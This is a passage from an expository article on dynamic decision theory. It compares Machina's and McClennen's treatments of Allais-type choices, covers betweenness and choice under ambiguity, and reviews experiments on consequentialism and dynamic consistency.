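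In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, Rabinowicz (1995) also allows for degrees of resolution. A sophisticated chooser looks ahead but does not adapt her later preferences to her plan, while a resolute chooser adapts them completely. Rabinowicz argues that the two approaches are compatible. His "wise" chooser foresees how far she will adapt and plans accordingly. This requires giving up both separability and the coincidence of forms. Suppose again that the lottery is worth $2,300 to her in a fresh choice. If having made the plan would raise this to $2,450, she enters and takes the lottery. If the plan would raise it only to $2,350, she knows she would take the $2,400, so she chooses the side option.

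This seems like better advice for most people than either pure policy. A person has no reason to pay for a machine if she can keep a resolution, but she should not plan on keeping one if she can't. The advice leaves open whether she ought to become more resolute, which is the question McClennen tried to answer.

### How the two answers differ

Machina's rule and McClennen's resolution lead to the same act in all of these Allais-type trees. At McClennen's second choice, Machina's agent still counts the .66 chance of nothing that she has already borne, so she compares a .34 chance of $2,400 with a .33 chance of $2,500 and takes the lottery. Lotito calls the two models "substantially equivalent" and treats their agents as the same kind of person. Machina listed resolute choice among the precursors of his formal approach.

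Etchart-Vincent sees a larger difference. In Machina's account, the agent's later preferences already favour the plan, which makes resolution "effortless". Mom does not have to resist flipping the coin again. McClennen's agent, on this reading, needs strength of will, or at least a reason for her later self to cooperate.

| | Machina | McClennen |
|---|---|---|
| What each rejects | Consequentialism | Separability, which is the same condition |
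| Is the agent tempted at the later point? | No, she already prefers to continue | Yes, on the usual reading, and she must align herself with the plan |
| What justifies keeping to the plan | Risks she has borne still affect what she wants | Her earlier and later selves gain by coordinating |
| Range of problems | Risky choices by people with stable, non-separable preferences | These, and also changes of taste and cases like the toxin puzzle |

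McClennen's theory is less clear about temptation than it looks in the table. Lotito says the resolute agent makes a choice she "disprefers". But under McClennen's formal definition of dynamic consistency, at the second choice she judges the lottery acceptable and the $2,400 unacceptable. She would judge otherwise only if she faced the choice as a new problem. So under the formal definition, she need not feel any more tempted than Machina's agent. Rabinowicz also describes resolute choice as adjusting one's preferences to the plan rather than acting against them.

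Each reading raises a problem for McClennen. If she still prefers the $2,400 when she takes the lottery, critics can say that she acts irrationally at that moment. If her preference has changed, she acts as she prefers, but McClennen has to explain why adopting a plan should change what she wants. Machina has an easier explanation, since his agent cared about the whole lottery all along, but it doesn't apply to everyone who finds a plan hard to keep.

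Hammond's potential addict is one such person. She has borne no risk that could make her want to stop. Lotito notes that a resolute person in her position would take the drug for a while and then stop, and McClennen at least tries to explain why she should. Her case is also the one where resolution is hardest to believe in, because addiction is partly the loss of the ability to carry out such plans.

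The two theories could also give different answers if someone reached the second choice without having thought about it beforehand. Machina's agent would still have borne the .66 chance of nothing and would take the lottery. McClennen's agent would have no resolution to keep, so it is less clear why she should pass up the $2,400. Later writers compare resolute choice with updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything, whether or not it made a plan.

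## How economists responded, in theorems and in experiments

Machina's article became a standard reference in economics. EconPapers, an index of economic research, listed 376 citations of it in March 2025. The philosopher Adam Morton reviewed McClennen's book in *Mind* in 1992, and Mahmoud El-Gamal, an economist at the California Institute of Technology, reviewed it in *Economics and Philosophy* a year later. Morton thought the book important but "quite hard going, often unnecessarily so", with thirty-six conditions on rational choice that all go by acronyms. He found the toxin puzzle helpful but very peculiar, and wanted detailed examples of risk-taking and promise-keeping. He also suggested judging the theory by putting agents with different strategies into computer models of repeated games and seeing how they fare.

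Ten years after the book, Starmer agreed with Machina that people who violate independence need not be dynamically inconsistent. But he was more interested in which condition on dynamic choice people actually break, and few researchers had tested this.

### A weaker consequentialism

Gul and Lantto thought that a risk a person has already borne should matter only if it changes what she can still obtain. They formalized this as a condition called weak consequentialism, which applies when she reaches a choice where every option was already available to her at the start. If one of these options was among her best at the start, taking it must still be optimal.

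Even this restricts her preferences among lotteries. Suppose she is indifferent between lotteries A and B. She can take A at once, or enter a gamble that gives her a choice between A and B with probability p and otherwise gives her B. Entering and taking B gives her B either way, while entering and taking A gives her a mixture of A and B. If nothing in this tree is better than A and B, then taking A must be optimal when she reaches the choice. So the mixture must be as good as A.

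It cannot be better either. Suppose some mixtures were better than both A and B, as a coin flip is for Mom. Among the best mixtures, pick the one with the smallest chance of A. Call it M, and let p be its chance of A. Now let her either take A at once or enter a gamble. With probability p, the gamble lets her choose between A and M, and otherwise it gives her B. Entering and planning to take A gives her M overall, which is the best she can do. By weak consequentialism, planning to take M at the later choice must also be optimal. But that plan gives her a smaller chance of A than M does, which contradicts our choice of M.

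A mixture of two equally good lotteries must therefore be exactly as good as either, a property called betweenness. Gul and Lantto proved that a dynamically consistent person satisfies weak consequentialism if and only if her preferences satisfy betweenness, provided they are continuous and she prefers higher chances of better outcomes.

Betweenness is weaker than independence and leaves room for the Allais choices. One theory that satisfies it is weighted utility, which Soo Hong Chew and Kenneth MacCrimmon proposed in 1979. It averages utilities but gives some outcomes extra weight. Suppose that $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 0.85 and 1, and that getting nothing counts three times as heavily as the other outcomes. The sure million is worth 0.85. The lottery with a .10 chance of $5 million and a .89 chance of $1 million is worth

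(.10 × 1 + .89 × 0.85) / (.10 + .89 + .01 × 3) = 0.840

so she takes the million. In the other Allais choice, the .10 chance of $5 million is worth 0.0357 and the .11 chance of $1 million is worth 0.0336, so she takes the shot at $5 million. The value of a mixture is always a weighted average of the values of its parts, which is why betweenness holds.

Betweenness also makes decision trees easier to solve. Gul and Lantto showed that within any one tree, a person who satisfies it acts like an expected utility maximiser, although her utility function may differ from tree to tree. Once she has the right function, she can work backwards from the end. To find it, she can guess a value halfway between the worst and best prizes, check whether any plan is worth at least that much, discard half of the range, then repeat. With prizes between $0 and $5 million, ten rounds bring her within $5,000 of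 the best plan's value. At the urn with ten colours, each round takes ten comparisons, so she makes about a hundred comparisons instead of searching through 1,024 complete plans.

But betweenness excludes some popular models, including most versions of rank-dependent utility. The cautious chooser with w(p) = p² is indifferent between $1 million for sure and a .707 chance of $5 million, which both have a value of 1 to her. A coin toss between the two has a value of only about 0.85. Gul and Lantto called the experimental evidence on betweenness inconclusive. By 2000, Starmer considered it clear that people violate betweenness, often by disliking mixtures as this chooser does. These violations make Gul and Lantto's theory less useful for describing people, but they don't refute betweenness as a standard of rational choice, which is how Gul and Lantto defended it.

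### Preferences after many borne risks

Kim Border and Uzi Segal raised a different problem in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences* (1994). They showed that if a person with smooth preferences follows Machina's rule, her later preferences can come arbitrarily close to expected utility.

The cautious chooser at Raiffa's urn moved some way in this direction when orange paid $1 million. If the chance of drawing a white ball is r instead of .11, then after drawing one she values an option with a chance a of at least $1 million and a chance b of $5 million at

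(1 − r + ra)² + (rb)² = (1 − r)² + 2r(1 − r)a + r²(a² + b²)

The coefficient of a is about 16 times that of the squared terms when r is .11, and 198 times when r is .01. By then she ranks options almost entirely by their chance of paying at least $1 million, like an expected utility maximiser who barely distinguishes $1 million from $5 million. But if orange pays nothing, she ranks options by a² + b² however small r becomes, because her weighting function is flat at zero.

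This is a problem for Machina because most people come to a decision after years of risks that did not materialize. If all of these count, their preferences should often be close to expected utility, and it is hard to explain why so many still make the Allais choices. Machina could reply that only some past risks count, but that again raises the question of where a decision tree begins.

Peter Wakker, an economist, objected to letting forgone events matter. He calls consequentialism "forgone-event independence", the idea that an event a person knows did not happen should not affect her choice, because it can no longer affect what she will receive. Wakker did not want to give up dynamic consistency either, and Starmer reports that he compared its absence to a split personality. His objection is close to Hammond's, and Mom's refusal to flip again is just as hard to reconcile with it.

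### When the probabilities are unknown

Economists met the same conflict when they studied ambiguity, where people don't know the probabilities. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, uses an Ellsberg urn holding 30 amber balls and 60 that are blue or green in an unknown mix. A person wins a prize if the ball drawn is green, and otherwise bets on amber or blue for the same prize. Suppose she judges each plan by its lowest possible chance of winning. Planning to bet on blue gives her a two-thirds chance whatever the mix, while planning to bet on amber could give her as little as one-third. But once she learns that the ball is not green, blue might have no chance, while amber still has at least one-third. If she judges the bets afresh, she switches to amber.

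Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff (2007, 2009) keep dynamic consistency and drop consequentialism, as Machina did. In their model, how a person updates her beliefs depends on her plan. For example, after learning that the ball is not green, she might set aside the mixes with very few blue balls, so that blue still looks best.

Siniscalchi instead models a sophisticated chooser, who foresees that she will switch. If she can leave at the start with an option worth one-half, she leaves, because she expects to bet on amber and values that plan at only one-third. Siniscalchi describes her by how she ranks whole decision trees at the start, without treating her as several selves. If she would like to commit to blue but values a tree that offers both bets no more than one that offers only amber, an observer can infer that she expects to choose amber.

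Hill argues that the conflict rests on a misstated version of dynamic consistency, which assumes that the person planned for exactly two messages, "green" and "not green". If she thought she might also hear nothing, her initial bet covered several contingencies, and her preference after one message need not match that bet. Hill also proves that if she did expect exactly those two messages, dynamic consistency, properly stated, requires initial beliefs that do not produce Ellsberg's choices.

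### Testing what people do

Experiments can show which theory describes people, and whether people carry out plans in the way McClennen thought possible, but they cannot settle which of these responses is rational. If people ignore risks they have already borne, Hammond can say that they reason well, while Machina can say that ignoring those risks is a mistake for anyone who violates expected utility.

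Plans are hard to observe in an experiment. A subject who only states a plan has little reason to choose it carefully. If the experimenter makes the plan binding, the subject no longer has to carry it out herself, and the experiment is partly meant to test whether that matters. Paying her for one of several tasks, chosen at random, also turns the whole session into one large decision tree, and predicting her choices in it requires assumptions about the same conditions the experiment is testing.

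Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, ran an experiment with real money that did not rely on such assumptions. The common ratio effect, the pattern in McClennen's tree, is a switch from the safer prize to the riskier one when both chances shrink in the same proportion. The experiment tested four conditions on dynamic choice, and subjects violated one, timing independence. This condition requires a person to make the same choice whether she decides before or after a chance event, so it is essentially dynamic consistency. Starmer found the violation surprising because most proposed models, including Machina's and McClennen's, imply timing independence. The only exception he knew of was Karni and Safra's model of sophisticated choice.

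Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005), in *Are bygones bygones?*, tested consequentialism more directly. Each subject had one real task, which could end in a choice between £8 for sure and a .8 chance of £14. Some subjects made this choice immediately. Others first faced a risk that gave them a one-in-four chance of reaching the choice and otherwise left them with nothing. Some of them took this risk in a single step, picking one of eight squares, six of which were losing. The rest took it in six steps, picking six of eight squares, one of which was losing. Of 377 subjects, 144 reached the choice.

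| Before the choice | Subjects who chose | Share who took the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| No risk | 48 | 56% |
| One risk | 50 | 48% |
| Six risks | 46 | 52% |

If subjects showed the common ratio effect and followed Machina's rule, more of them should have gambled after surviving a risk, because they would have compared a .20 chance of £14 with a .25 chance of £8. Slightly fewer did, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The subjects' answers to hypothetical questions afterwards did show the common ratio effect. For example, 54 percent preferred a .75 chance of £30 to £18 for sure, but 88 percent preferred a .15 chance of £30 to a .20 chance of £18. Only four of the 144 subjects mentioned the past when explaining their choice.

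The groups were small, so the difference between subjects who had survived a risk and those who had not had a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The data are consistent with an effect of up to about 11 points in Machina's direction, but probably not with one as large as the 34-point shift in the hypothetical questions. The data are weaker evidence against McClennen, because nobody asked the subjects to make a plan and some may not have had one.

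The check for the common ratio effect matters because a test of Machina's rule would reveal little without the effect, and experiments do not always produce it. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reexamined 14,909 observations from 39 articles and found that the effect depends systematically on how researchers design and run the experiment.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *Are Bygones Bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2010) discusses a study of the television game *Deal or No Deal*, where contestants' willingness to take risks seemed to vary with their earlier luck. But contestants with different histories did not face essentially the same decision, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the past.

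Hey and Paradiso (1999), in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, had 40 students in York bid for three versions of the same problem: a sequential one, one in which they had to commit to a plan at the start, and one that offered the final lotteries directly. In one of the three sets of problems, the average bids were £4.51, £2.42 and £3.92. In all three sets, students bid significantly less for the version with the plan, while their bids for the other two versions did not differ significantly.

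This result does not fit sophisticated or resolute choice. A sophisticated chooser should pay at least as much when she can commit as when she can't, and a resolute one should pay the same in both cases. Hey and Paradiso suggest that people may not know what they will want later, or may like to put decisions off. But the bids may not be a reliable measure of value, since students bid £7.77 on average for another sequential problem in which no plan had an average payoff above £2.40.

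Valuations can still help distinguish types of chooser. The myopic and sophisticated choosers at Raiffa's urn both took B, so their choices alone could not tell them apart. In *Naive, resolute or sophisticated?* (2009), Hey and Lotito therefore observed both how people valued decision trees and what they chose in them. Most subjects were naive (myopic, in the terms used here) or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated. This suggests that the 1998 violations of timing independence came more from people who failed to foresee their changes of plan than from people who planned around them, and that a good number of people can choose resolutely.

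People's choices between single lotteries may not show how they choose in decision trees. *When Allais meets Ulysses* (2014) reports an experiment that tested the same subjects for independence, dynamic consistency, consequentialism and reduction. More than a quarter of them satisfied independence but violated two of the other three conditions, which is possible because the two violations can cancel out. For example, a person might switch from A to B when a choice comes in stages, and back to A when she has to commit in advance.

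In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020), Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues tested the two conditions with 157 subjects in Rotterdam. A bag held 200 numbered cards. Of the 100 with odd numbers, 33 were red and 67 were blue or yellow in an unknown mix, and the even cards had the same composition. Subjects chose one colour to bet on if the card drawn was odd and one if it was even, for a prize of €10. Betting on blue for odd and yellow for even was a hedge that won on exactly 67 cards, one more than betting on red for both. The experimenters then announced whether the card was odd or even, which removed the hedge, and subjects chose a colour again.

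The conflict should arise for people who dislike unknown chances. An earlier test had classed 51 subjects this way. Of these, 47 percent violated dynamic consistency and 26 percent violated consequentialism. The pattern was clearer among the 22 who had chosen a hedge, since 17 switched to red and only four kept their first choice. Many of the others had bet on red for both from the start. They could satisfy both conditions, but only by passing up the extra winning card.

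Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that models meant to describe people should give up dynamic consistency rather than consequentialism. An earlier experiment by Dominiak and colleagues (2012) supports this conclusion, with the same share of all subjects, 73 percent, satisfying consequentialism. But the Rotterdam subjects did not know that they would receive information and choose again, so they had no reason to plan their second choice. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether they could have kept to a plan. By Hill's standard, those who switched to red may not have been inconsistent.
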